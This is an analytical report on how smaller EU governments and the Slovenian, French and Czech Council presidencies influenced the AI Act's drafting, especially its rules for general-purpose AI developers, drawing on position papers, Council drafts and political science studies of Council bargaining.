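The first row shows the least surprising and probably the most important finding. A government whose views are close to everyone else's ends up close to the outcome, even if it says nothing. For each extra point of extremity in a government's position, the outcome is about three-quarters of a point further from that position. Much of what counts as success in the data may therefore come from holding mainstream views.

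Network capital measures how well a government's negotiators are connected to the other delegations. In Golub's data it ranged from 0.54 to 3.72, so the difference between the worst- and best-connected governments corresponded to about 16 points on the scale. This would be a large effect, and a small state can build connections without having more voters. The effect disappears under unanimity, presumably because a government with a veto does not need allies.

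Much of the research on these connections draws on interviews and surveys led by the political scientist Daniel Naurin. According to Bicchi and Arregui, his team asked negotiators in 11 Council committees and working groups about their cooperation with other governments. It repeated the exercise seven times between 2003 and 2021 and collected 618 responses. A correlation between connections and success does not prove that connections cause success, because delegations may seek out governments they expect to be on the winning side.

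Studies of the same data disagree about whether it helps to have the Commission as an ally, which researchers on small states often recommend. Golub finds no significant benefit from being close to the Commission's position, while Warntjen finds that the Commission's support is one of the best predictors of success. One reason to be cautious about Warntjen's result is that the study counts the Commission as supporting a government if both are on the same side of the midpoint between the status quo and the final outcome. The outcome is thus part of the measure meant to explain it, which could produce some of the correlation.

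Speaking up more often is not a reliable sign of influence. *Everyone's a winner (almost)* (Cross, 2013) examined how governments' interventions during negotiations relate to their success. A summary published by LSE (2013) reports that governments which intervened more tended to get outcomes further from their positions. This is probably because governments spoke more when they were losing, not because speaking hurt them. Similarly, a government that wrote many position papers during the AI Act negotiations may have been influential, or it may have been unhappy with the draft.

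### Does chairing the Council help?

Researchers have given three incompatible answers to whether holding the Council presidency helps a government get its way. It may help, because the chair has drafting power and inside knowledge. Jonas Tallberg, a political scientist whose work Warntjen summarises, argues that in the last stages the chair can also misrepresent the Parliament's position to the other governments to get a result it prefers. It may make little difference, because the Commission sits in the trilogues and can expose such tactics, and unhappy governments can wait for the next chair. Or it may be a burden, if the chair sacrifices its own interests to get a deal and look impartial. *The Presidency Effect* cites evidence that governments in the chair vote against laws or abstain less often than others do, and sometimes change their positions.

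Warntjen tested whether governments did better than the two models predicted more often while they held the presidency. They did, but only if they held it in the final stage, when the law was signed. Under the pivot model, a typical government without the Commission's support had a 14.5% chance of doing better than predicted. Holding the presidency at the end raised this to about 31%. The effect was also significant under the compromise model. Chairing the Council at the time of its first-reading agreement brought no reliable benefit.

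*The council presidency in the European Union* (Thomson, 2008) and *The Power of the Presidency in EU Council Decision-making* (Schalk and colleagues, 2007) also found an advantage at the end of the process, as did Golub. All four studies analysed the same first round of DEU interviews, so they show that the result holds under different statistical methods but do not confirm it independently.

The finding is also hard to apply to the AI Act, because Warntjen dates the final stage by a law's signature. The AI Act was signed in June 2024, during Belgium's Council presidency, but Spain had closed the deal with the Parliament six months earlier. Under the same rule, the advantage on the Omnibus would go to Ireland, which assumed the presidency a week before the signature, even though Cyprus had negotiated the text. It seems more plausible that the advantage comes from controlling the last bargaining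 round, in which case Spain had it in 2023 and Cyprus in 2026. Czechia brokered the Council's own position in 2022, but the nearest equivalent stage in Warntjen's data brought no reliable benefit.

The evidence that the chair can speed a law up or slow it down is more varied. Häge compared six negotiations and found that when a file was one of their priorities, presidencies held more working party meetings, involved ministers earlier and started talks with the Parliament sooner. Warntjen later found that chairs from countries with low domestic standards scheduled fewer meetings on health and safety at work. The United Kingdom, which had serious objections to a law on working time, stalled the talks during its 1992 presidency. But a hostile chair can usually delay a file by only six months, a small part of the three years the AI Act took.

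### Influence or luck?

A government can get what it wants because others wanted the same thing. Philosophers and political scientists who study power call this luck. A government has influence only if it changes the outcome, and nobody can directly observe what the outcome would otherwise have been.

Warntjen's solution is to count a government as successful only if the outcome is closer to its position than the model predicted. In the invented dispute over foundation models, if the final law came out at 60, a smaller state at 80 would be 20 points from the outcome. With population weights, the compromise model predicted 36, which is 44 points from the state's position, so the state did better than expected. With equal weights, the model predicted 65, about 15 points away, so the state did worse. Whether the state counts as successful therefore depends on an assumption about power, which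 is what the test is meant to measure.

Beating the prediction also would not show which government was responsible. With population weights, all 22 smaller states would have beaten it together, along with Spain and Poland. The Parliament might also have wanted strict rules and moved the text by itself. Warntjen tries to account for this by controlling for the support of the Parliament and the Commission. Such controls can separate the effect of holding the presidency from the effect of having powerful allies, but only when there are many cases to compare. Warntjen has hundreds, and a study of a single law has one.

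No published study appears to have scored the governments' positions on the AI Act in this way. The third version of the DEU data ends in 2019. *DEU IV* (Bicchi and Arregui, 2026) covers 113 disputed issues from 2019 to 2024, but its new data concentrate on party groups in the European Parliament and list the Council as a single actor. The public description does not name the laws included. Other research on the Act has different aims. For example, Anne Goldmann and Sandra Plümer studied narratives about AI in the Parliament and found that they changed little after the launch of ChatGPT, according to CAIS's *How the European Parliament discussed AI* (2026).

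Even good scores would miss some kinds of influence. Bicchi and Arregui point out that interview datasets do not capture the stage before a negotiation, when powerful actors can keep an issue off the agenda. These datasets also handle alliances between governments, party groups and lobbyists badly. Researchers have tried using software to compare the wording of drafts, but the early programs treated minor and major amendments alike. Newer language models could do better, but they would need member states' individual positions, which the Council rarely publishes.

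For the AI Act, the best available method is therefore to trace particular clauses through the drafts. The most convincing evidence of a small state's influence would be a written request, dated before the change, for wording that then appeared in the presidency's text and that neither the Commission, the Parliament nor a large state had asked for. Statements from several participants, preferably including opponents, that the presidency had conceded a point to secure that government's vote would also be strong evidence. When a small state held the presidency, the test is whether the text moved towards that state's earlier position even though most other governments had argued for something else in their comments.

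A match between a government's wishes and the final law is much weaker evidence of influence, especially if the government stated those wishes only once the result was clear. A mismatch does not prove that the government failed, since it may have prevented something worse.

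## What did smaller governments ask for when the AI Act was proposed?

In October 2020, six months before the Commission proposed the AI Act, 14 governments told it in writing what kind of law they wanted. Over the next year and a half, the smaller governments with public positions mostly wanted a narrower law than the Commission did, with a tighter definition of AI and a limited set of high-risk uses. Some also wanted better protection for people affected by AI systems. In their general statements, these governments barely mentioned general-purpose models, which later caused the main dispute.

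### The paper of 14 states

Ministers from 14 countries signed a position paper called *Innovative and Trustworthy AI: Two Sides of the Same Coin*. The text on the Czech government's website is undated, but *Politico* reported on it on 8 October 2020, according to a summary on the website AI-Regulation. By that account, Denmark initiated the paper and the governments sent it to the Commission.

Eleven of the 22 smaller member states signed: Belgium, Czechia, Denmark, Estonia, Finland, Ireland, Latvia, Luxembourg, the Netherlands, Portugal and Sweden. France, Poland and Spain also signed, but Germany and Italy did not.

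A Polish government page, gov.pl's *Artificial Intelligence Development* (2020), lists the same 14 countries and presents the paper as the common position of the D9+, a group of states with similar views on digital policy. The paper does not use the name D9+. In June 2020, D9+'s *Responsible AI enabling the economy towards a post COVID-19 world* (2020) announced that the group would seek a joint position with other member states, so the 14 were probably D9+ members plus some partner countries.

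These 14 governments asked the Commission to first check which risks existing laws already covered, then propose binding rules for the rest. They did not want to block the AI Act, although 14 governments are enough to block a law.

The smaller governments wanted high-risk AI to be "the exception rather than the rule". They argued that sector and application alone could not determine whether a use was risky, because that test would cover too much AI and reflect only where companies were already using it. They wanted risk to be judged by both how much damage a system could do and how likely that damage was.

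Beyond that, the ministers preferred soft law: self-regulation, technical standards and a voluntary European label. The label would show customers which products used "secure, responsible and ethical AI", giving companies a commercial reason to do more than the law required. The ministers did not say who would award the label or check the products that carried it. Without checks, a company could benefit from the label without making its product any safer.

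The Commission's proposal of April 2021 provided for voluntary codes of conduct instead of the label. The Commission had suggested a label for AI outside the high-risk category in its white paper of February 2020, so the 14 governments got less on their most concrete request than the Commission had offered before they wrote.

The proposal was closer to the 14 governments' paper on the question of high-risk AI. It classed specific uses in eight areas as high-risk, such as software for selecting job applicants, rather than whole sectors. But the heads of all the EU's governments also asked for a clear and objective definition of high-risk AI in October 2020, and the Commission had received 1,215 responses to its public consultation. This resemblance is therefore weak evidence that the 14 governments changed the Commission's mind.

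### Denmark's negotiating mandate

Denmark has left an unusually full public record because its government presents its negotiating positions to parliament's European Affairs Committee. The government can go ahead unless a majority objects. It sought its mandate for the AI Act in a memorandum, *Notat til Folketingets Europaudvalg* (30 May 2022).

The main ideas predated the AI Act proposal. In a paper from the 2019–20 parliamentary session, the Danish Government supported new European rules for serious risks that existing laws did not handle well, such as discriminatory decisions and irreversible injuries.

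In the 2022 mandate, the government wanted the definition of AI to cover only what really is AI, and wanted to limit the high-risk category to uses that could cause significant, hard-to-repair harm. Additions to the high-risk list would need a specific risk assessment and predictable criteria. The government was also sceptical of letting the Commission change parts of the law through delegated acts.

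But Denmark also supported binding rules, with fines, bans on certain uses and assessments of high-risk systems before they reach the market. It favoured codes of conduct for other AI, provided they did not simply copy the high-risk requirements. The government argued that copying them would in practice put all AI under the strictest rules. It still hoped the codes would lead to a European label. Denmark already had a national one, D-mærket, and two Danish business associations wanted the EU to recognise it or spread it to other countries.

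The government had become slightly less wary of regulation since its memorandum of 8 October 2021, *Forslag til forordning om kunstig intelligens* (2021). In October it had wanted the law to address "serious" risks, but the mandate refers simply to risks. It had wanted to keep compliance burdens as low as possible, and now wanted costs to be in proportion to benefits. It also now supported data-quality requirements.

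Denmark, however, moved towards looser limits on live facial recognition and similar technology. In October 2021 the government considered its use justifiable in certain "strictly limited" situations, but in May 2022 it dropped the words "strictly limited" when describing police use. Denmark had an opt-out from EU justice policy, so the rule it was negotiating on police use would not bind Danish police.

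In both memoranda, the government wanted national authorities to enforce the law and each country to decide how to organise them. By May 2022, it also wanted European supervision of cases that were large or crossed borders. Under the final Act, the AI Office supervises general-purpose models, the biggest of which clearly fit that description.

This request came before the final rules, but the timing alone does not show that Denmark was responsible for them. The Danish position statements do not mention general-purpose AI, and the argument for European supervision applies to any large technology company.

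The memoranda contain much less about other countries. They have a section on other governments' expected positions, or on the state of the negotiations, but it never names a government that holds a particular view. Denmark may have left the names out to be tactful, since it had to keep negotiating with these governments.

According to the memorandum of 17 November 2021, *Rådsmøde (telekommunikation) den 3. december 2021* (2021), most governments supported the proposal's aims but found its definition of AI and its high-risk requirements complicated. Several were still working out their positions because the law affected so many policy areas. Seven months after the proposal, a government with a clear position could therefore still argue for it before others had decided. In May 2022, Denmark reported that it had sent joint comments with "like-minded" countries, which it did not name, on regulatory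 sandboxes, in which companies can test new systems under an authority's supervision.

### What other governments wrote

More direct evidence comes from the written comments that Slovenia's presidency asked governments to submit by 26 October 2021. The Council of the European Union's *Artificial Intelligence Act* (2021) collects comments from 17 governments on the first 29 articles and four annexes. A companion table, *Artificial Intelligence Act (Articles 1-29, Annexes I-IV)* (2021), adds Hungary, Ireland and further comments from France. Of the 19 governments in the two documents, 15 were smaller states. Slovenia counted 18 replies in its progress report, perhaps because one arrived late.

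These were restricted working papers, but in January 2022 the Council released part of the main table with some passages deleted. One deletion falls between the Czech and Danish general comments, where Italy, Malta, Latvia, Austria and Estonia would appear if the table followed the order of its title page. The public version may therefore omit the general views of several smaller states.

The Netherlands, a mid-sized state, sent ten general comments even though it had only a caretaker government. It feared that the broad definition of AI and the broad high-risk areas would together burden organisations whose algorithms posed minimal risk. It asked for tools, roadmaps and checklists to help small firms comply, and for an explicit exclusion of national security.

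The Dutch government also wanted national governments to have more say over changes to the annexes, which listed the AI techniques and the high-risk uses. It proposed changing the high-risk list through implementing acts, which give governments a vote. It apparently also wanted to be able to remove items from that list, although the English wording is unclear.

But the Netherlands also wanted to clarify some protections and was considering whether others were needed. The Commission's draft listed systems for assessing "students" as high-risk, and the Dutch government wanted to make clear that this included pupils in primary and secondary schools. It was also examining whether people affected by AI had enough legal protection and whether the Act needed further measures against human rights violations. It asked the other governments to put quality before speed.

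**Czechia** was more sceptical of the law's basic design. The Chamber of Deputies of the Czech Republic's *Opinion on the application of the Principles of Subsidiarity and Proportionality* (2021) summarises the government's position of May 2021. The government supported the proposal's aims but warned against harming competitiveness and exports. It also pointed out that the definition of AI could cover ordinary statistical methods such as linear regression. By the autumn, it still doubted that the EU needed one law for all sectors, and thought the Commission had not shown that separate rules for areas such as health, transport and policing would not be enough.

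The Czech parliament's European affairs committee approved the government's position in June 2021, but some of its own recommendations were stricter. It wanted a third party, not the manufacturer, to assess the risks of systems that seriously affect people's lives. It also supported strict liability for damage caused by AI, under which the operator would have to pay even if it was not at fault.

**Slovakia** argued that the proposal dealt mainly with safety, as product law does, and relied heavily on technical standards written by private bodies. It wanted equally effective tools to protect health and fundamental rights. It also warned that because the Act would fully harmonise the rules, any use of AI that it did not ban or restrict would automatically count as lawful.

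Slovakia's objection to a short high-risk list is serious. If countries cannot add their own restrictions, leaving a use off the list may remove protection rather than let each country decide. Slovakia's conclusion is slightly overstated, since other EU laws, such as those on data protection and discrimination, still apply to unlisted uses. But a shorter list could still reduce protection, and the 14 ministers did not discuss that drawback in 2020.

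Slovakia also asked the Council's lawyers whether the EU had the power to regulate some of the areas the proposal covered, including national security, and whether the Commission could lawfully receive such broad delegated powers.

**Belgium** wanted to test the law with companies before it applied. It also pointed out that AI systems "can be repurposed for various uses", a problem that later became central to the debate on general-purpose models. It asked whether the user, the developer or the supplier should be responsible for reducing risks, and feared that contracts would shift all the responsibility to the user. Its comments were about AI systems in general, and particularly liability, so they were not a request for rules on general-purpose models.

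Sweden's and Finland's positions are much less detailed. In its general comments, Sweden asked for clarification of how the Act related to data protection law. The Finnish Parliament's *Valiokunnan lausunto SuVL 3/2021 vp* (2021) records that Finland's government supported the proposal's general aim. It also mentions Finland's support for small firms, but in connection with the digital transition rather than the Act's duties.

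### Positions by issue

The date in each cell identifies the source. October 2020 refers to the 14 states' paper, and May 2021 to the Chamber of Deputies' summary of the Czech government's position. October 2021 and May 2022 refer to Danish memoranda, and November 2021 to the Council's table of comments.

| Government | Definition of AI | High-risk list | General-purpose AI | Burdens on firms | National security | Enforcement |
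| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| The 14 signatories | Oct 2020: must be clear | Oct 2020: the exception, based on impact and probability | | Oct 2020: practical guidance to reduce uncertainty, especially for small firms | | |
| Denmark | Oct 2021: too broad. May 2022: only real AI | May 2022: only significant harm that is hard to repair | | May 2022: costs in proportion to benefits; sandboxes to help small firms | May 2022: respect the existing division of powers | May 2022: national, with European supervision of large or cross-border cases |
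| Netherlands (mid-sized) | Nov 2021: too broad | Nov 2021: more say for governments over changes; cover schools | | Nov 2021: tools, roadmaps and checklists for small firms | Nov 2021: exclude explicitly | |
| Czechia | May 2021: broad enough to include regression | | | May 2021: no harm to competitiveness or exports | | |
| Slovakia | Nov 2021: may the Commission update it? | Nov 2021: may the Commission update it? | | | Nov 2021: may the EU regulate it? | Nov 2021: what happens to authorities' independence? |
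| Belgium | | | Nov 2021: systems can be repurposed (a related point) | | | Nov 2021: test the rules in practice |
| France | | | | | Nov 2021: exclude explicitly | |
| Germany | | | | | | |

The November 2021 entries in the table reflect general comments. Governments also commented on individual articles, so a government with an empty cell may still have had an opinion. Austria, Estonia, Ireland and others sent comments but are not in the table.

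Participation was broad. The Council of the European Union's *Artificial Intelligence Act* (2022) collects the comments that 21 governments, including 18 smaller states, made on Articles 30 to 85 in early 2022. Cyprus, Greece, Luxembourg and Romania are the only smaller states missing from all three tables, though Luxembourg had signed the 2020 paper.

### Did the smaller states form a bloc?

Denmark was at the centre of a loose group that wanted a limited and business-friendly law. The evidence does not show a bloc of smaller states, because France, Spain and Poland had also signed the group's paper and half of the smaller states had not. The absence of a signature does not prove that a state disagreed, since Denmark may not have asked it to sign.

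The alliances changed from issue to issue. Denmark, the Netherlands and Czechia worried about the definition of AI, while Denmark, the Netherlands and Slovakia questioned the Commission's power to change the law later. Limiting that power was probably the clearest interest these smaller states shared. A government that has argued over a list of high-risk uses has good reason to object if the Commission can then rewrite it. They did not win this argument on every provision, since the final Act still lets the Commission change the computing threshold through delegated acts.

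But their aims also conflicted. Denmark supported a single law for all sectors, while Czechia doubted that one was necessary. Denmark also wanted to keep the high-risk category narrow, which would have heightened Slovakia's concern about unlisted uses. A Council presidency could not satisfy all the smaller states by moving the text in one direction.

France agreed with many of the smaller governments on the general approach, and with the Netherlands that the Act should explicitly exclude national security. The French government feared that the EU's Court of Justice might otherwise interpret the Act as covering it. But France gave more attention to the police and security services. It wanted the Act to state that governments could use AI for public security if the use was justified, proportionate and controlled. It also wanted to exclude prisons from the definition of publicly accessible spaces,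 where the proposal restricted live facial recognition.

The comments also differed in form. France supplied new legal wording that the presidency could copy into a draft, which is more useful than a general concern when a presidency needs a compromise text quickly. Slovakia explained that it had no drafting suggestions because the deadline was short and there were too many articles to review. Denmark was still coordinating its ministries' views and reserved the right to send more proposals. This evidence covers only one file and a few governments, but it is what one would expect if small administrations struggle to keep up.

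Germany cannot be compared in the same way because it did not sign the 2020 paper and appears in none of the three tables of comments. Its federal election in September 2021 and the coalition talks that followed may explain its absence that autumn, though the Netherlands commented before it had a new government. Germany may have expressed its views in meetings or separate papers.

### What the early positions imply for general-purpose models

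The 2020 paper addressed a different question from the later dispute over foundation models. The 14 governments were discussing particular uses of AI, such as recruitment or medical software. They favoured voluntary tools, and France argued for a voluntary approach again in November 2023, this time with Germany and Italy. But a government could want few uses classed as high-risk and still favour binding duties for the companies that develop the largest models.

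Lighter rules for users and stricter rules for developers could both serve the business interests of a country that has many small firms building products on AI models but no large model developer. If a developer has to test its model and explain its limits, a small firm that builds on the model has less to find out for itself. Belgium had already pointed to this issue when it asked who should reduce the risks.

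## How did the Slovenian and Czech presidencies change the treatment of general-purpose AI?

Belgium had asked who should reduce an AI system's risks. The Commission's proposal of April 2021 left this unclear for systems that could serve many purposes, and three Council presidencies then gave different answers. Slovenia's draft of November 2021 exempted the developers of general-purpose AI. France's draft of May 2022 gave them duties. Czechia kept the duties but left the details to a later implementing act, and ministers adopted that version on 6 December 2022. All these drafts concern general-purpose AI "systems"; the separate rules for models came in 2023.

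Suppose one company develops a language model and another builds it into software that ranks job applicants. The Commission's proposal listed recruitment as a high-risk use and tied duties to a system's "intended purpose", meaning the use its provider has in mind. The maker of the recruitment tool would therefore have had to manage the tool's risks, check the quality of its data and document how it worked. The model's developer had no particular use in mind, so it would probably have had none of these duties, but the proposal did not settle the point.

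### Slovenia exempts the developer

Slovenia's draft of 29 November 2021, the Council of the EU's *Presidency compromise text* (2021), favoured developers of general-purpose AI. Under a new Article 52a, selling or using a general-purpose AI system would not by itself bring the system under the Act. The draft also changed the definition of "intended purpose" so that such systems would never count as having one. *Slovenian presidency proposal to exclude GPAI from scope* (2021), a summary by the think tank Open Future, quotes the recital's examples of what these systems do, which include speech recognition, translation and question answering.

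Anyone who gave a general-purpose system a regulated purpose would have legally become its provider. In the example, the maker of the recruitment tool would have carried all the high-risk duties. Article 52a did not require the developer to help, so unless the tool maker could negotiate access, it might have been responsible for training data it had never seen. The article also covered anyone who used a general-purpose system for a regulated purpose, so an employer that asked the language model directly to rank applicants would have had the same duties as a software company.

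Slovenia justified its approach in the Council of the EU's *Progress report* (2021) by arguing that the provider of a general-purpose system may have little or no influence over whether a product that uses the system complies. This is true of some duties, such as making sure that a human checks a tool's ranking of applicants. But the tool's maker has just as little influence over how the provider trained and tested the model, and Slovenia's draft did not address that.

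The origin of the exemption is harder to establish. Slovenia could draw on written comments from 18 governments, its working party meetings, and a half-day video conference on 15 October, where telecoms ministers asked for more work on the law's scope and definitions and on the burden for small firms. The progress report does not attribute Article 52a to any of these sources. It does record that several governments thought providers would carry most of the duties, and that the division of duties along the supply chain might need reconsidering. Article 52a instead left the duties with companies that built on somebody else's model.

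Slovenia had time to redraft only the first seven articles and three annexes, along with a few related provisions, so it must have considered the exemption for general-purpose AI fairly important. Because it had not signed the 2020 paper by 14 governments, that paper gives no earlier Slovenian position to compare with the draft. The exemption may have been Slovenia's own preference or a suggestion from a delegation or lobbyist, and neither document contains enough evidence to show which.

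The exemption lasted less than six months. *Proposed EU AI Act—Presidency compromise text* (Kazim, Güçlütürk and colleagues, 2022), a commentary submitted in March 2022, listed general-purpose systems among the draft's new exemptions. By the time the journal published it in June, France had deleted the article from the draft law.

### France gives the developer duties

France's draft of 13 May 2022, the Council of the EU's *Text de compromis de la présidence* (2022), replaced Article 52a with Articles 4a to 4c. It was another restricted document, which Open Future has put online. The new articles covered any general-purpose system, including open-source software, that people might use as a high-risk system or as part of one. The developer in the example would have had duties because its model could rank job applicants, even if nobody had yet used it that way.

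Article 4b took most of its requirements from the high-risk rules: risk management, data governance, technical documentation, instructions for use, and accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity. It left out logging and human oversight, which depend more on the finished product. The developer would have checked its own compliance, with no outside assessor, and kept the documentation for ten years. It would also have had to monitor its system after release and give the tool maker the information it needed to comply, while protecting trade secrets "as appropriate". Article 4b did not apply Article 62, on reporting serious incidents, to the developer, so that duty would have stayed with the tool maker.

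The draft had two large exceptions to Article 4b. The first, for small and medium-sized companies, would have spared them a lot of paperwork but made little sense as a safety rule, since a small company can release a powerful model. The second applied to developers who, in good faith, excluded high-risk uses in their instructions. The exclusion did not count if the developer had sufficient reason to think that people might misuse the system. The developer of a popular language model could hardly claim that nobody would use it to screen job applicants. Even so, the exception would have given developers a reason to write broad disclaimers and leave regulators to challenge them.

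France said it aimed to balance the duties of developers against those of the companies that build on their systems. It was probably responding to other governments. The Council of the EU's *Consolidated table of comments* (2022) contains comments from 21 governments on the part of Slovenia's draft that included Article 52a. Slovenia, which no longer held the presidency, was one of them. The Future of Life Institute's *General Purpose AI and the AI Act* (2022) reports that several governments had suggested changes to the article and that France was reviewing them.

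The Future of Life Institute, an advocacy group that wanted the Act to keep up with rapid progress in AI, was itself trying to influence the text. But its paper is unlikely to have caused the change, because it dates from the same month as France's draft and describes the review as already under way. France's own preference is not a convincing explanation either, because eighteen months later France argued against binding rules for foundation models. France may have changed its mind in the meantime, but the evidence better fits a presidency responding to the other delegations.

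This also suggests a limit to what a small state's presidency can achieve early in a negotiation. Slovenia could decide what the other governments discussed first, but it had no control over the text after its six-month term ended.

### Czechia leaves the details for later

Czechia took over the presidency in July 2022 and opened with a debate on a paper of policy options. It then produced four versions of the text in about five months, taking new comments from the governments between versions. The important change to the treatment of general-purpose AI came in September. In a restricted draft published by the civil liberties group Statewatch, with Council of the EU (2022) as its covering note, the presidency said it wanted to tailor the requirements to such systems. Open Future's *New Czech presidency compromise proposal* (2022) explains that the requirements would no longer apply directly,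 and that the Commission would have to adopt implementing acts specifying how they should apply.

The Council of the EU's *General approach* (2022) contains the final version, which covered every requirement for high-risk systems, including those on logging and human oversight that France had left out. But the requirements would apply to general-purpose systems only once the Commission had adapted them to account for technical feasibility and market developments, which it had to do within 18 months of the Act's entry into force. If this clause had survived and the Act had still entered into force on 1 August 2024, the deadline would have been February 2026, six months after the actual duties for general-purpose models began to apply.

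The duty to help companies further down the chain applied without an implementing act, although the Commission could adopt one to specify what information developers had to share. Czechia also reworded the exceptions, requiring developers to exclude "all" high-risk uses rather than "any", the more ambiguous word in France's text. Where France had required developers to act on "statistically significant trends" of misuse, the Czech text required them to respond to any misuse they knew about, but only with measures proportionate to its scale and seriousness.

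Leaving aside the exceptions, the drafts would have divided the duties like this:

| Draft | Developer of the language model | Maker of the recruitment tool |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Commission, April 2021 | No specific duties | All high-risk duties |
| Slovenia, November 2021 | Explicitly exempt | All high-risk duties, with no right to the developer's help |
| France, May 2022 | Most high-risk requirements, a self-assessment, and a duty to help the tool maker | All high-risk duties, with the developer's help |
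| Czechia, December 2022 | A duty to help the tool maker; the high-risk requirements once an implementing act has adapted them | All high-risk duties, with the developer's help |

None of these drafts treated a model's capabilities as a risk in themselves. A developer's duties depended on whether someone could use its system for one of the listed high-risk purposes, such as recruitment. The developer of a model that could help plan a cyberattack would have had no extra duties for that reason. This is the biggest difference between the Council's 2022 position and the final Act, which places the heaviest duties on developers of the most capable models.

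### Why postpone the decision?

This solution suited Czechia, which had warned in 2021 that the Act could harm competitiveness, because an implementing act would delay the costs and leave room to reduce them. It also suited the Netherlands, Denmark and Slovakia, which had wanted to limit the Commission's power to change the law later. In its summary of the text, the Council stressed that member states would "keep the final say". This slightly overstates their control, since the Commission would still write the drafts they voted on. But the procedure would have given governments a vote and the Parliament no veto, which would appeal to almost any government, whatever its views on AI.

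Postponement also made agreement easier. Governments that wanted strict rules could point to the long list of requirements, while those that wanted light rules could hope to weaken them in committee. The ambassadors agreed unanimously on 18 November to send the text to ministers without changes, and ministers adopted it unanimously on 6 December. (Agence Europe's *Artificial intelligence, EU Council adopts its position for future interinstitutional negotiations* wrongly gives 18 November as the date of adoption.) The 27 governments had mostly agreed on who would decide how strictly to regulate general-purpose AI, so their unanimity does not show that they agreed on how strict the rules should be.

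On the available evidence, lobbying explains less of this. Bitkom (2022), the German digital industry association, rejected implementing acts because it thought such a central question belonged in the law itself. It also wrote that it disagreed with the Council's underlying logic. Other companies may have preferred a delay and said so privately, but at least one large industry group did not get what it asked for.

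Czechia's interests aligned with the other governments' demands, so it is impossible to tell from the draft which mattered more. This is consistent with research on earlier laws, which found that chairing the Council at this stage brought no reliable advantage.

### A request from Denmark and Belgium

One small change has a much clearer origin. On 10 October 2022, Belgium sent the presidency detailed wording on several articles, some of it supporting a Danish proposal. Its paper, the Council of the EU's *BE comments on 2nd part of 3rd compromise proposal* (2022), was restricted at the time but is now public. Belgium wanted Article 4a to mention two other articles, to make clear that developers of general-purpose AI could join regulatory sandboxes and follow voluntary codes of conduct. Both references appeared nine days later in the Council of the EU's *Fourth Presidency compromise text* (2022)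 and stayed in the version that ministers adopted.

This is close to the strongest evidence that could be expected, although a larger state may have asked for the same thing. The change was also minor because it gave developers two options and no new duties, though it matches Denmark's earlier support for codes of conduct.

Denmark and Belgium had less success with their more ambitious requests. They wanted to oblige the Commission to specify, within 18 months, what information developers had to share, but the final text only allowed it to do so. They also suggested that if trade secrets prevented a developer from sharing information, other companies should be able to rely on the developer's entry in an EU database. The recruitment firm in the example could then have built on the developer's own compliance check without seeing confidential details. The final Article 4b does not include that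 provision.

The final text has an 18-month deadline for the main requirements, with wording very similar to Belgium's. But Czechia's September draft had already obliged the Commission to adopt the implementing acts, so Belgium may have copied the presidency's wording.

Belgium also worked with Bulgaria, Denmark, Estonia, Hungary, Slovakia and Spain on "common specifications", which are technical rules that the Commission can write if the European standards bodies fail to produce suitable standards. The seven governments wanted to limit when the Commission could do this, and wanted its specifications repealed once a proper standard existed. The Council's final position limited the Commission's discretion for general-purpose AI as well as high-risk systems. The September draft already contained similar conditions, so the seven were pushing to tighten a restriction that the presidency had accepted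 in principle. Six of them were smaller states, but they were working together to limit the Commission's power rather than to change how safe AI models should be.

### Other changes that affected safety

The definition of AI became narrower in two steps. Slovenia limited it to systems that work out how to reach human-defined goals by "learning, reasoning or modelling", to exclude traditional software. Czechia then limited it to machine learning and systems that reason from encoded knowledge. It also replaced the Commission's power to change the list of AI techniques by delegated act with a power to specify the techniques by implementing act. This gave the Netherlands part of what it had requested, although the Commission would still change the high-risk list by delegated act.

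Czechia favored a narrower definition, but Denmark and the Netherlands had also found the original too broad. Czechia also did not get everything it wanted. It had objected to covering linear regression, but the draft it put to governments in summer 2022, *Presidency compromise text for Artificial Intelligence Act* (Council of the EU, 2022), mentioned statistical techniques as examples of machine learning. By November, the text specifically included logistic regression, a closely related method, which suggests that the presidency was not writing only for itself. The dispute made no difference for general-purpose AI, since a language model is a machine learning system under any of these definitions.

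The filter on high-risk systems mattered more for protection. Under the Commission's proposal, a system was high-risk if its use was on the list. Czechia added an exception for systems whose output is "purely accessory" to a decision and therefore unlikely to create a significant risk. Software that ranks job applicants would presumably have remained high-risk, because the ranking affects who gets an interview, but software that only converts CVs to a standard format might not have. The Commission would have had a year to specify which outputs counted as purely accessory, again through an implementing act.

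An earlier Czech wording, in the Council of the EU's *MEMBER STATE comments on first part of third compromise proposal on AIA*, also included a test of whether a system's output took effect without human approval. The final version dropped this test. That was probably an improvement, because a person who approves hundreds of rankings a day may not really be checking them.

The filter seems to have come mainly from the delegations. It was a response to several governments' concerns that the broad categories would cover harmless systems, according to a press report, Agence Europe's *Czech Presidency of EU Council wants to review European Commission's powers*. Czechia and Denmark had both signed the 2020 paper that called for high-risk AI to be the exception, but so had France. In July 2022, France wanted even deeper cuts to the high-risk list for critical infrastructure, according to a trade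 press report, Biometric Update's *Czech presidency hopes to shape AI Act*. The same report adds that the Council could use some exemptions as bargaining chips with the Parliament. If so, parts of the Council's position were weaker than the rules governments expected in the final law.

Czechia's text removed three uses from the high-risk category, including police analysis of crime data, but added two: critical digital infrastructure, and life and health insurance.

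The exclusion of national security began with Slovenia, whose draft exempted AI that served "exclusively" military or national security purposes. The Czech presidency's December text went further and excluded any use of AI for military, defence or national security purposes, even if the provider had first sold the system to civilians. A company that sold a language model to both recruiters and an intelligence agency would still have had to follow the rules for its civilian product, but the agency's use would have been outside the Act.

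France and the Netherlands had both asked for an explicit exclusion in 2021, and Agence Europe attributes the exclusion to the wishes of several member states. There is no sign that Slovenia or Czechia was its main proponent. France also got the exemption it had requested for prisons from the limits on live facial recognition. Slovenia's draft did not include this exemption, but Czechia's did by the summer of 2022. France may have added it, since it revised the policing and justice provisions during its own presidency that spring.

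The Czech text also added support for enforcement by requiring the Commission to set up a central pool of independent experts and to designate at least one EU testing facility, which could advise national authorities. Such help would be most useful to countries that cannot afford many AI specialists of their own. Belgium had argued in October that national authorities needed more skills and that the Commission should support them. Belgium was discussing sandboxes, however, so its comment is only weak evidence that small administrations prompted the new provisions.

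### Sweden inherits a finished position

OpenAI released ChatGPT on 30 November 2022, twelve days after the ambassadors had agreed on the text and six days before ministers adopted it. The Council of the EU's *General Approach on AI Act* (2022), which announced the Council's position, described the result as "a delicate balance". Reopening the text for such a new product would have been difficult.

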